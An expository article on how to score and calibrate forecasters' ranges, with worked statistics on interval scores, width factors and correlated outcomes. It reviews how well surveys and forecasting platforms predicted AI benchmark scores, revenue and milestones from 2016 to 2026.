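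For the invented SWE-bench forecast of 74%, 85% and 93%, the outcome of 80.9% lies at about the 32nd percentile if each side of the median follows half a bell curve in percentage points, and at about the 29th if the curve is in logits. The choice of scale matters little here because the outcome is close to the median.

If a forecaster's distributions are all correct, about a tenth of outcomes will fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on, so a histogram of the percentiles will be roughly flat. The next table sorts the ten outcomes of each invented forecaster from the first section into five equal percentile bins, assuming bell-shaped forecasts.

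| Invented forecaster | 0–20 | 20–40 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well set | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Roughly flat |
| Centred 6 points too low | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Tilted upwards |
| Too narrow | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | U-shaped |
| Too wide | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Humped |

The histogram of outcome percentiles is U-shaped when forecast distributions are too narrow, because many outcomes fall in the tails, and has a hump when they are too wide, because outcomes gather near the middle. Outcomes pile up at the high percentiles if forecasts are consistently too low, and at the low percentiles if they are consistently too high.

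A histogram can also take on a distinctive shape by chance. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, use the binomial distribution to show how far each bar might stray by luck. With ten outcomes and five bins, each bin should hold two on average, and any number from zero to four is unremarkable. Neither end of the U in the table is therefore surprising alone. But the two end bins together hold eight outcomes where four were expected, and eight or more would occur by chance only 1.2% of the time. A scorer who mainly cares about width should decide before seeing the data to pool the end bins.

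If forecasters publish only a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, the scorer can still use a cruder version with four bins, which should contain 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of outcomes. Wallis (2001) recasts tests of interval forecasts as chi-squared tests, which compare observed counts with expected ones, and considers their exact distributions in small samples. The four-bin count shows bias more clearly than coverage does, and the scorer doesn't have to guess the shape of the distribution.

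Diebold and his co-authors show the value and limits of the histogram with 8,000 simulated financial returns. The volatility of these returns changes over time, and extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. One of their forecasts for the second half of the series was a fixed bell curve with the right average variance. It produced a histogram with bumps in the middle and at both ends, because more returns were small or extreme than the curve predicted. Widening or narrowing that forecast would fix one fault and worsen the other.

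Diebold and colleagues then replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of the first 4,000 returns and used it unchanged as the forecast for every day. The histogram became almost perfectly flat, but large errors still came in runs because the forecast ignored changes in volatility. A histogram can be flat even when the ranges are too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones, so they also examine how the percentiles relate to earlier ones.

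### The interval score and its relatives

Anyone who knows that coverage will be the only test can manipulate it. A forecaster could answer "0% to 100%" on eight benchmark questions and name a single absurd value on the other two. Coverage would be exactly 80%, and none of the ten answers would be useful. The interval score removes this incentive by charging for both width and misses:

S = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,
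S = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
S = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, y is the outcome, and α is the probability left outside, so an 80% interval has α = 0.2 and 2/α = 10. Lower scores are better. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the rule to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Robert Winkler in 1972. They put a minus sign in front of the formula so that higher scores are better, so the sign convention is worth checking before comparing published scores.

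Two hypothetical forecasters give 80% intervals for the SWE-bench question, one from 75 to 95 and the other from 85 to 92. The outcome was 80.9. The first interval contains it, so its score is its width, 20. The second is only 7 points wide but misses by 4.1 points, so its score is 7 + 10 × 4.1 = 48. If the outcome had been 88, the narrower interval would have had the better (lower) score, 7 rather than 20. One question can't settle which forecaster is better, so scorers average over many.

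Because of the factor of 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by putting the ends of the interval at the percentiles they really believe in. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the lower end of an 80% interval. Lowering that end by one point adds 1 to the width, but it also has about a 10% chance of reducing the penalty by 10, which is 1 on average, so the forecaster gains nothing. If the chance of falling below the end were 20%, the same change would reduce the penalty by 2 on average and still add only 1 to the width. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the systematic development of these rules to the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

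Lower scores are better. Among the four invented forecasters, the one with well-set ranges averages 20, the one whose ranges are too wide averages 24, the one whose ranges are too narrow averages 25, and the one whose ranges are centred too low averages 33. The last two forecasters' ranges both contain the outcome 50% of the time, but the ranges centred too low miss by more. Each answer of "0% to 100%" would score 100.

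Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation in which three methods had nearly the same coverage. Each method produced 100,000 intervals at the 95% level for a series whose uncertainty changed from step to step. Lower is better for the scores below.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct percentiles given the current state | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
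| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method scores worse than the first, even though it looks best on coverage and width. Its average width is small because it shrinks the interval to a single point when uncertainty is greatest, which is when a useful interval would have to be widest. The resulting misses are large enough to account for the worse score.

Rankings by coverage and by score also differ in real tests. In the language-model forecasts that Qin and Andriushchenko collected, GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4, 74.6% against 75.3%, but a clearly better interval score. The quantities in their questions varied widely in size, so they took logarithms of the interval ends and the outcome before scoring. Time horizons should also be scored on a log scale. A range from 4 to 16 minutes and one from 4 to 16 hours both span two doublings,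 but their widths in minutes are 12 and 720, so the second would dominate any average.

Scores for forecasters who answered different questions aren't directly comparable, since some questions are harder. Gneiting and Raftery describe a common remedy, the skill score, which measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. If the reference scores 24, the forecaster 20 and a perfect forecast 0, the skill is (24 − 20)/24, or 17%. For AI capability, the reference could be an extrapolated trend. Skill scores are generally not proper, so forecasters can sometimes score better by reporting something other than what they believe. For yes-or-no forecasts under the standard quadratic score, this gain fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

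When the forecaster gives a full distribution, two other rules make use of all of it. The log score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 for values of x at or above the outcome and 0 below it. It measures the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and the step that a perfect forecast would have drawn. The CRPS comes in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

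If the two SWE-bench intervals came from bell curves, the forecast of 75 to 95 has a log score of 3.1 and a CRPS of 2.7 points, against 5.8 and 6.1 for the forecast of 85 to 92. Both rules favour the wider forecast, as the interval score does. On the log score, the gap means the wider forecast gave the outcome about 15 times as much density. A single surprise can worsen the log score almost without limit, because the density far out in a thin tail is close to zero. Gneiting and colleagues describe the CRPS as more robust. In their weather simulation, both rules ranked the ideal forecaster above the master forecaster with three biased students, with a CRPS of 0.56 against 0.61, although the two had almost identical histograms.

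Some statisticians think that intervals are a poor basis for comparing forecasts. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018) recommends replacing them with full distributions, because various popular methods for comparing miscalibrated intervals fail two conditions that a sensible loss function should meet. A full distribution carries more information, and asking forecasters for five percentiles instead of two takes little extra effort. But scoring distributions still requires judgement, because Diebold and his co-authors prove that no ranking of two incorrect distributions can suit every user. A company that only needs the chance of passing 93% might prefer a forecast with an accurate upper tail and a poor median, while an investor might prefer the reverse. Only the correct distribution is at least as good as any other for every user. The scorer should therefore choose the rule before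 the outcome is known, based on how the forecast will be used.

### The width factor

A score can be used to rank forecasters, but it doesn't measure how much they should change their ranges. For that, they can use the width factor, which is the number they would have to multiply the width of their past ranges by to reach the stated coverage. A factor of 1.5 means the ranges should have been 50% wider.

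The first way to estimate it uses standardised errors. For each forecast, divide the distance from the median m to the outcome y by the forecast's standard deviation s:

z = (y − m)/s.

Under a bell curve, s is the width of an 80% interval divided by 2.56. If the errors are unbiased and the widths are right, z averages 0 and z² averages 1. If the true spread of errors is k times the stated one, z² averages k². The estimate of the width factor is therefore the root mean square of z:

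k = √[(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)/n].

*Use Normal Predictions*, a guide for amateur forecasters, applies this to two of its author's forecasts. The author expected Joe Biden to win 54% of the US popular vote in 2020, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and he won 52%. The author also expected 15,000 COVID deaths in Denmark by the start of 2022, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and there were 3,200. The z values are −0.67 and −2.36. Their squares average 3.0, and the square root of that average gives a width factor of 1.73.

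For a lopsided range, the scorer can calculate s from the side where the outcome fell, by dividing the distance between the median and that end of the 80% interval by 1.28. For any other shape, the scorer can convert the outcome's percentile to a z value using the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. For example, the 29th percentile becomes −0.55.

The second way needs only coverage. The ends of an 80% interval lie 1.28 stated standard deviations from its centre. If those intervals contain only 50% of outcomes, the same distance must equal 0.674 true standard deviations, because that is how far a bell curve extends on each side to cover its middle half. The true spread is then 1.28/0.674 = 1.9 times the stated one. In general,

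k = Φ⁻¹((1 + L)/2) / Φ⁻¹((1 + C)/2),

where L is the stated level, C is the coverage, and Φ⁻¹ converts a cumulative probability into standard deviations.

| Coverage of 80% intervals | Width factor |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 1.90 |
| 40% | 2.44 |

Both methods assume bell-shaped errors with no bias. The four invented forecasters show what happens when a small sample doesn't fit that description.

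| Invented forecaster | Factor from standardised errors | Factor from coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Well set | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Centred 6 points too low | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| Too narrow | 2.27 | 1.90 |
| Too wide | 0.57 | No estimate |

The biased forecaster's factor of 1.71 is misleading because average z² equals the variance of z plus the square of its mean, so bias raises the factor too. Applying it would widen ranges that needed to be shifted. Subtracting the average error first, and dividing by n − 1 instead of n because that average was estimated from the same data, reduces the factor to 1.20.

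The methods disagree for the overprecise forecaster because of one outcome, 11 points above the middle, which accounts for 43% of the total squared error. Without it, the factor from standardised errors would fall from 2.27 to 1.81. Squaring makes this method sensitive to rare large surprises, and readers of *Use Normal Predictions* objected that many real quantities have fatter tails than a bell curve. The coverage method is not affected by the size of a miss, but it fails when every outcome is a hit. The formula then gives an absurd factor of zero, so seven hits in seven provide no usable estimate.

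A single factor can also hide differences within a record. On Qin and Andriushchenko's questions, coverage of the 90% intervals ranged from 79.1% for the best model to 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. If errors are bell-shaped, those intervals would need to be 1.3 and 1.9 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. But most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, and less than 65% of answers above 100,000. A factor calculated from the whole set would therefore widen the ranges too much for small quantities and too little for large ones.

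An estimate from a few outcomes is very uncertain. If errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the sum of n squared z values divided by the square of the true factor follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the true factor runs from k√(n/b) to k√(n/a), where k is the estimated factor and a and b are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution. For five outcomes with an average z² of exactly 1, k is 1, a is 0.83 and b is 12.8, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.5. The past ranges may have been up to 60% too wide, or may have needed to be up to two and a half times as wide.

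| Independent outcomes, average z² of 1 | 95% interval for the width factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

For the two forecasts about Biden and Denmark, the interval around 1.73 would run from 0.9 to 10.9. *Use Normal Predictions* warns that such a small record leaves a lot of uncertainty.

Testing standardised errors still requires fewer outcomes than counting hits. If 80% intervals have a true coverage of 60%, they need to be wider by a factor of 1.52. Detecting this takes about 21 independent outcomes with standardised errors, compared with 36 for the coverage test at the same error rate and power. This advantage depends on the errors being close to bell-shaped.

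### Outcomes that share a cause

The calculations so far treat outcomes as independent, but in AI they often aren't. If one company releases a much stronger model in November, year-end scores may rise on a dozen benchmarks at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect the release will be too low on all of them. A measurement fault can also affect many outcomes at once, for example when most of them come from METR's task suite.

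The effective number of outcomes expresses this loss of evidence. Suppose n outcomes have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

whereas the average of m independent outcomes would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent ones.

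| Correlation | 7 outcomes | 20 outcomes | 100 outcomes | No limit on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The last column is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, benchmarks with the same shared cause can never count as more than two independent outcomes, however many are added. The coverage test needs 36 independent outcomes, which would require an average correlation below 0.03. A scorer gains more from outcomes in different years, or on measures affected by different events, than from more benchmarks on the same date.

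The formula needs the correlation between the quantities being averaged. If hits correlate at 0.5, a forecaster with true coverage of 80% would get seven hits in seven 58% of the time under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated hits, instead of 21% if the hits were independent. The width factor depends on the correlation between squared errors. If the errors follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, their squares have a correlation of 0.25, so seven outcomes count as 2.8 independent outcomes for judging width but only 1.75 for judging bias. If we round 2.8 to 3, a width factor of 1 has a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.7, compared with 0.7 to 2.0 for seven independent outcomes.

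Forecasts with overlapping periods are correlated even when the forecaster makes no mistakes. Someone who gives a one-year range every quarter has four ranges open at once, and a surprise in one quarter can push all four outcomes in the same direction. Gneiting and colleagues note that even for ideal forecasts made k steps ahead, the percentiles at which outcomes fall can depend on each other up to k − 1 steps apart. For the quarterly forecaster, k is 4, so only ranges made at least a year apart can count as separate evidence without further assumptions.

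Few AI records are long enough to estimate ρ. Scorers can instead group outcomes by their likely shared cause, such as the same test suite or model release, and count the groups. They can then repeat the calculation with correlations of, say, 0.2 and 0.5 and report whether the verdict changes.

If 339 experts each gave ranges for five questions, there would be 1,695 ranges but only five outcomes to check them against. Suppose only 30% of the experts' 80% intervals contained the answer to one of those questions. The experts might generally give ranges that are too narrow, or an unlikely event might have surprised a well-calibrated panel, and asking another thousand experts would not show which. A larger panel is still useful for comparing forecasters with one another, because everyone who answered the same questions faced the same surprises.

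## How forecasters' ranges for AI progress have fared

Most published checks of AI forecasts compare a median with the outcome, which can reveal bias but not whether the ranges were too wide or too narrow. The main exception is the AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical answer, and Epoch AI has published how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

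### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest kept the survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and the organisers' own networks (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). After filtering, 421 respondents remained. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

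| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
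| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is December's revenue multiplied by twelve.

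Coverage averages 81% over the five benchmarks and 77% over all seven questions. The forecasters behind each percentage in the table all faced the same outcome, so only the average across questions is informative about calibration. If each question counts as one independent observation, the 95% interval for average coverage is about 72% to 91% for the benchmarks and 67% to 87% for all seven questions. The benchmark interval corresponds to a width factor between roughly 0.8 and 1.2. The true uncertainty is larger because the outcomes all came from the same year of AI progress and so are not fully independent.

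The revenue question had the worst coverage, mainly because the forecasts were biased low, with a median of about half the outcome. The coverage formula from the previous section gives a width factor of 1.6 for 57.7% coverage, but ranges widened by that much would still be centred far too low. The median Cybench forecast was also too low, by 20 points, while the forecasts for public attention were about three times too high. Epoch AI did not publish the ends of the intervals or whether the outcomes fell above or below them, so nobody can separate bias from width precisely.

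On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exact, but nearly a quarter of the forecasters' intervals missed the actual score. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI found that the earlier group's median was roughly 30 points too low and the later group's about 10 points too high, so the accurate overall median came from combining two groups that had both missed.

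### Starting points that were out of date

The survey listed the best result so far for each question, but several of these figures were wrong or out of date. It listed 35% for Cybench because the organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. For SWE-bench Verified, many respondents saw o3's score of 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues later explained that this score did not count under the survey's rules because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best valid score in December was 62%.

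The following calculation estimates how much these figures mattered by applying the growth implied by each median forecast to the better starting point. Growth is measured in logits for scores and as a multiple for revenue.

| Question | Starting point shown | Better starting point | Median forecast | Adjusted forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
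| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $22 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 18.7% | 40% | 33% | 40.7% |

The adjustment brings three of the four forecasts closer to the outcome, removing nearly half of the error on Cybench and revenue, but it makes the FrontierMath forecast worse. OpenAI reported the 24% FrontierMath score for o3, while 18.7% was the highest score in Epoch AI's tests, which also determined the forecast question's outcome. The adjustment is crude because respondents used different starting points and many did not extrapolate from one at all. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for revenue, applying the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed, and got at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so by this calculation most of the shortfall came from underestimating growth.

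Forecasters can avoid errors of this kind cheaply, without widening their ranges, by checking the latest result before they answer.

### How far the survey can be trusted

Between 35% and 39% of those who answered each question also gave a valid interval. People who gave one may have more forecasting practice than those who didn't, so the coverage figures may be higher than they would have been for the whole group.

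The results used to check the forecasts have weaknesses too. Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, and that newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web.

Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. It left the old score in the appendix and didn't mention the 85.8% coverage in its note about the change, so the coverage figure may predate the correction. A Manifold betting market that used AI Digest's figure, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025*, resolved to 70–80% on 17 January 2026. That range includes the corrected score but doesn't show which score Epoch AI used to calculate coverage.

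The correction turns intervals that ended between 66.3% and 72.6% into misses, and intervals that began between those scores into hits. Because the median forecast was 60%, more intervals probably ended in that range than began in it, so the true coverage is likely to be lower than reported if Epoch AI used the old score. If coverage on OSWorld fell by 10 points, the five-benchmark average would fall from 81% to 79%, which would not change the overall conclusion.

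Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median probability of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI records that all three increases happened, although in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the last of these questions unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its ratings. The median forecasts for the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26. This score is the average squared gap between a probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.25.

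Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on Planned Obsolescence that she registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, whereas the crowd's median was at least slightly too low on four of the five. She underestimated 2025 revenue as badly as the crowd did, expecting about $17 billion when the outcome was $30.5 billion, 1.8 times as much. For December 2026 she forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion, with a 60% interval from $60 billion to $300 billion. If she is wrong by a factor of 1.8 again, the outcome will still fall inside that range.

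### The forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasters did much worse a few years earlier. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. He reviewed the results for 30 June 2022 in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022). On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, forecasters expected 12.7% and the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on recognising deliberately altered images.

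The MATH forecast was centred too low and was too narrow. Hypermind's forecasters had expected a score above 50% by 2025, and it arrived three years early. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have missed by much less if the deadline had been a day earlier. But a good range should allow for an unexpected result shortly before the deadline, and this one gave almost no probability to scores that high.

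The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how spread out some forecasts could be. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the outcome without this limit, but he did not think his MATH interval would have. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 with software that had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

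Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. If his forecasts were well calibrated, two independent outcomes would both land in the middle half of the distribution a quarter of the time, so these results are weak evidence about whether his ranges were too wide. They do suggest that he had corrected the large bias of the year before. Metaculus users made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had until mid-August 2022 to learn from the first year's results, gave a range that contained the MATH outcome but again missed MMLU by a wide margin.

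The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, with some questions on AI progress. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

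| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities given to progress at least as fast as what occurred, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups were therefore too low on all four questions, though four related questions are a small sample. The same participants did not underestimate technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than occurred.

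These probabilities don't show whether the ranges were also too narrow. Steinhardt found some evidence on this in the same participants' forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. The experts set their 95th percentile closer to their median than the superforecasters did, but in August 2023 their forecasts looked better because they were centred higher. At that point Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. This suggests that the superforecasters' main problem was centring their ranges too low, though the comparison relies on forecasts made a year later rather than on outcomes.

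Starting from an outdated score probably contributed here too. In the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, around the time Google's Minerva model reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they failed to predict that result, and that some experts may have done better simply because they heard about it in time. By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts.

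Across all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. The medians of the participants' forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

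### Two expert surveys six years apart

Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 about when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their answers with progress up to 2023. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Their intervals ran from the year with a 10% chance to the year with a 90% chance, which makes them 80% intervals, though Alexander calls them 90% intervals. Only Angry Birds fell outside its interval, because AI had still not beaten the best players by the later year.

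The forecasts from the survey's repeat in summer 2022 looked far worse. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had been reached, all before the experts' median dates and eight before the year by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. Some had been reached before the survey began, including a poker milestone that was met in 2019 but that the experts expected in 2027. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, met five more.

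Eight misses out of nine overstates how badly the forecasts did, because a review within a year or so of a survey can only count milestones that were reached quickly. It is fairer to compare the eight misses with all 32 milestones. If the ranges were well calibrated, about three of the 32 would eventually be reached before their 10th-percentile dates. Eight or more would be reached that early about 1% of the time if the milestones were independent. They were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounts for five. The forecasts were still too late, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the raw count suggests.

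Luck may also partly explain the good result from 2016. Alexander found that the median milestone date moved back by three years between the surveys, although six years had passed. Experts who half-consciously answer "a few years from now" whenever asked will look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in another. The 2016 experts also gave inconsistent answers. Their median date for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2061, but their median for every occupation was 2138.

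Another review, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, reached a similar verdict with a different method. The experts' forecasts implied that nine milestones would happen by February 2023, and the review judged that ten had. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, and would have been worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29). These results depend on disputed judgements. For example, Alexander counts the history essay as achieved, but the review does not, because it found no good evidence of high marks by its cutoff date. Counting the essay would have raised the score to 0.24.

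### Metaculus and the hidden biases

A larger record comes from a set of questions on AI progress that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Their horizons ranged from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. An Open Philanthropy analysis (2023) converted each outcome to its percentile in Metaculus's combined forecast. Across all the questions, the percentiles did not differ significantly from an even spread, which suggests no overall bias.

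The errors differed by category, however. Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, as in the earlier example of the master forecaster with three students. An overall test of these percentiles would have wrongly reassured a user who only wanted to know about benchmarks, where the forecasts were too low.

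The analysis also found evidence that, when forecasts were too optimistic about progress, the lower half of the range was often much too narrow. In these cases, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, outcomes below the 10th percentile should be only a quarter as common as those between the 10th and the 50th. Price spikes for graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners, may explain the biggest misses on computing power. If so, several of these misses share a cause.

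Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by how much more probability density it gave to the outcome than a flat distribution over the question's range. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70 bits, or about 1.6 times the flat distribution's density, compared with 2.17 bits, or 4.5 times, for all numerical questions on the site. AI may be harder to forecast, but many of the AI questions also closed unusually long before their outcomes were known. Scores were no lower for longer-range forecasts. In a smaller Metaculus tournament on AI from 2019 and 2020, top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 bits on 11 numerical questions, with no detectable bias.

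### Intervals that cannot all be right

Sometimes we can show that a group's intervals are too narrow before anyone knows the outcome. If half of the group gives a range of 60–80% and the other half gives 85–95%, no outcome can fall inside more than half of the intervals. The group's coverage therefore can't exceed the largest share of intervals that contain the same value.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined the 90% intervals that readers of his website gave for 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, readers forecast the percentage of human participants that the best available AI system would outscore in a programming contest. No possible answer would fall inside more than half of their intervals, so at most half of them could be right. Under a bell curve, raising coverage from 50% to 90% would require intervals about 2.4 times as wide. Carlini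 found similar overconfidence across all the questions, though in February 2025 it was too early to grade any of the answers.

If the limit is well below 90% on most questions, the group's average coverage cannot reach 90%, whatever the outcomes. A limit of 50% on one question doesn't prove that any particular reader is overconfident, since well-informed readers may have given narrow ranges around the right answer. Some of the disagreement could also arise because readers interpreted the question differently, for example which contests count as "widely recognized".

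Carlini's readers performed very differently from those who gave intervals in the AI Digest survey, even though both groups volunteered through a website about AI. Carlini asked everyone for an interval, while AI Digest made intervals optional. He also asked for a higher confidence level and about a later date, both of which make the tails of the forecast matter more. AI Digest's coverage figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a typical interested reader's ranges will contain the outcome, particularly at the 90% level.

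### Panels and forecasts for 2026

Some recent expert forecasts have again been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to ask experts how well AI would score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

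The miss is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems at the time. A score of 14% therefore means about two solved problems, and 33% means five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but between them they had solved three different problems. On a set this small, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. The experts were still wrong, because the question was about the highest score, and the answer can no longer be below 33%. But a good range for such a small test needed to allow for a lucky run.

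LEAP's panelists also forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80% task success rate would be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, the increase in the 18 days after the survey opened was almost 90% of what the median expert expected by the end of the year.

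Both LEAP comparisons use medians, so they give evidence about bias in the forecasts but not about whether the ranges were the right width. The institute could calculate coverage from the panel members' percentiles once more questions resolve. The longest time horizon to date cannot fall, so the 8 May reading had already ruled out most of the lower half of a typical expert's distribution for it.

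Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include five pairs of tasks. In each pair, she gave the easier task an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and the harder one a 20% chance, so each pair works much like a 60% interval on a scale of difficulty. She assessed these forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

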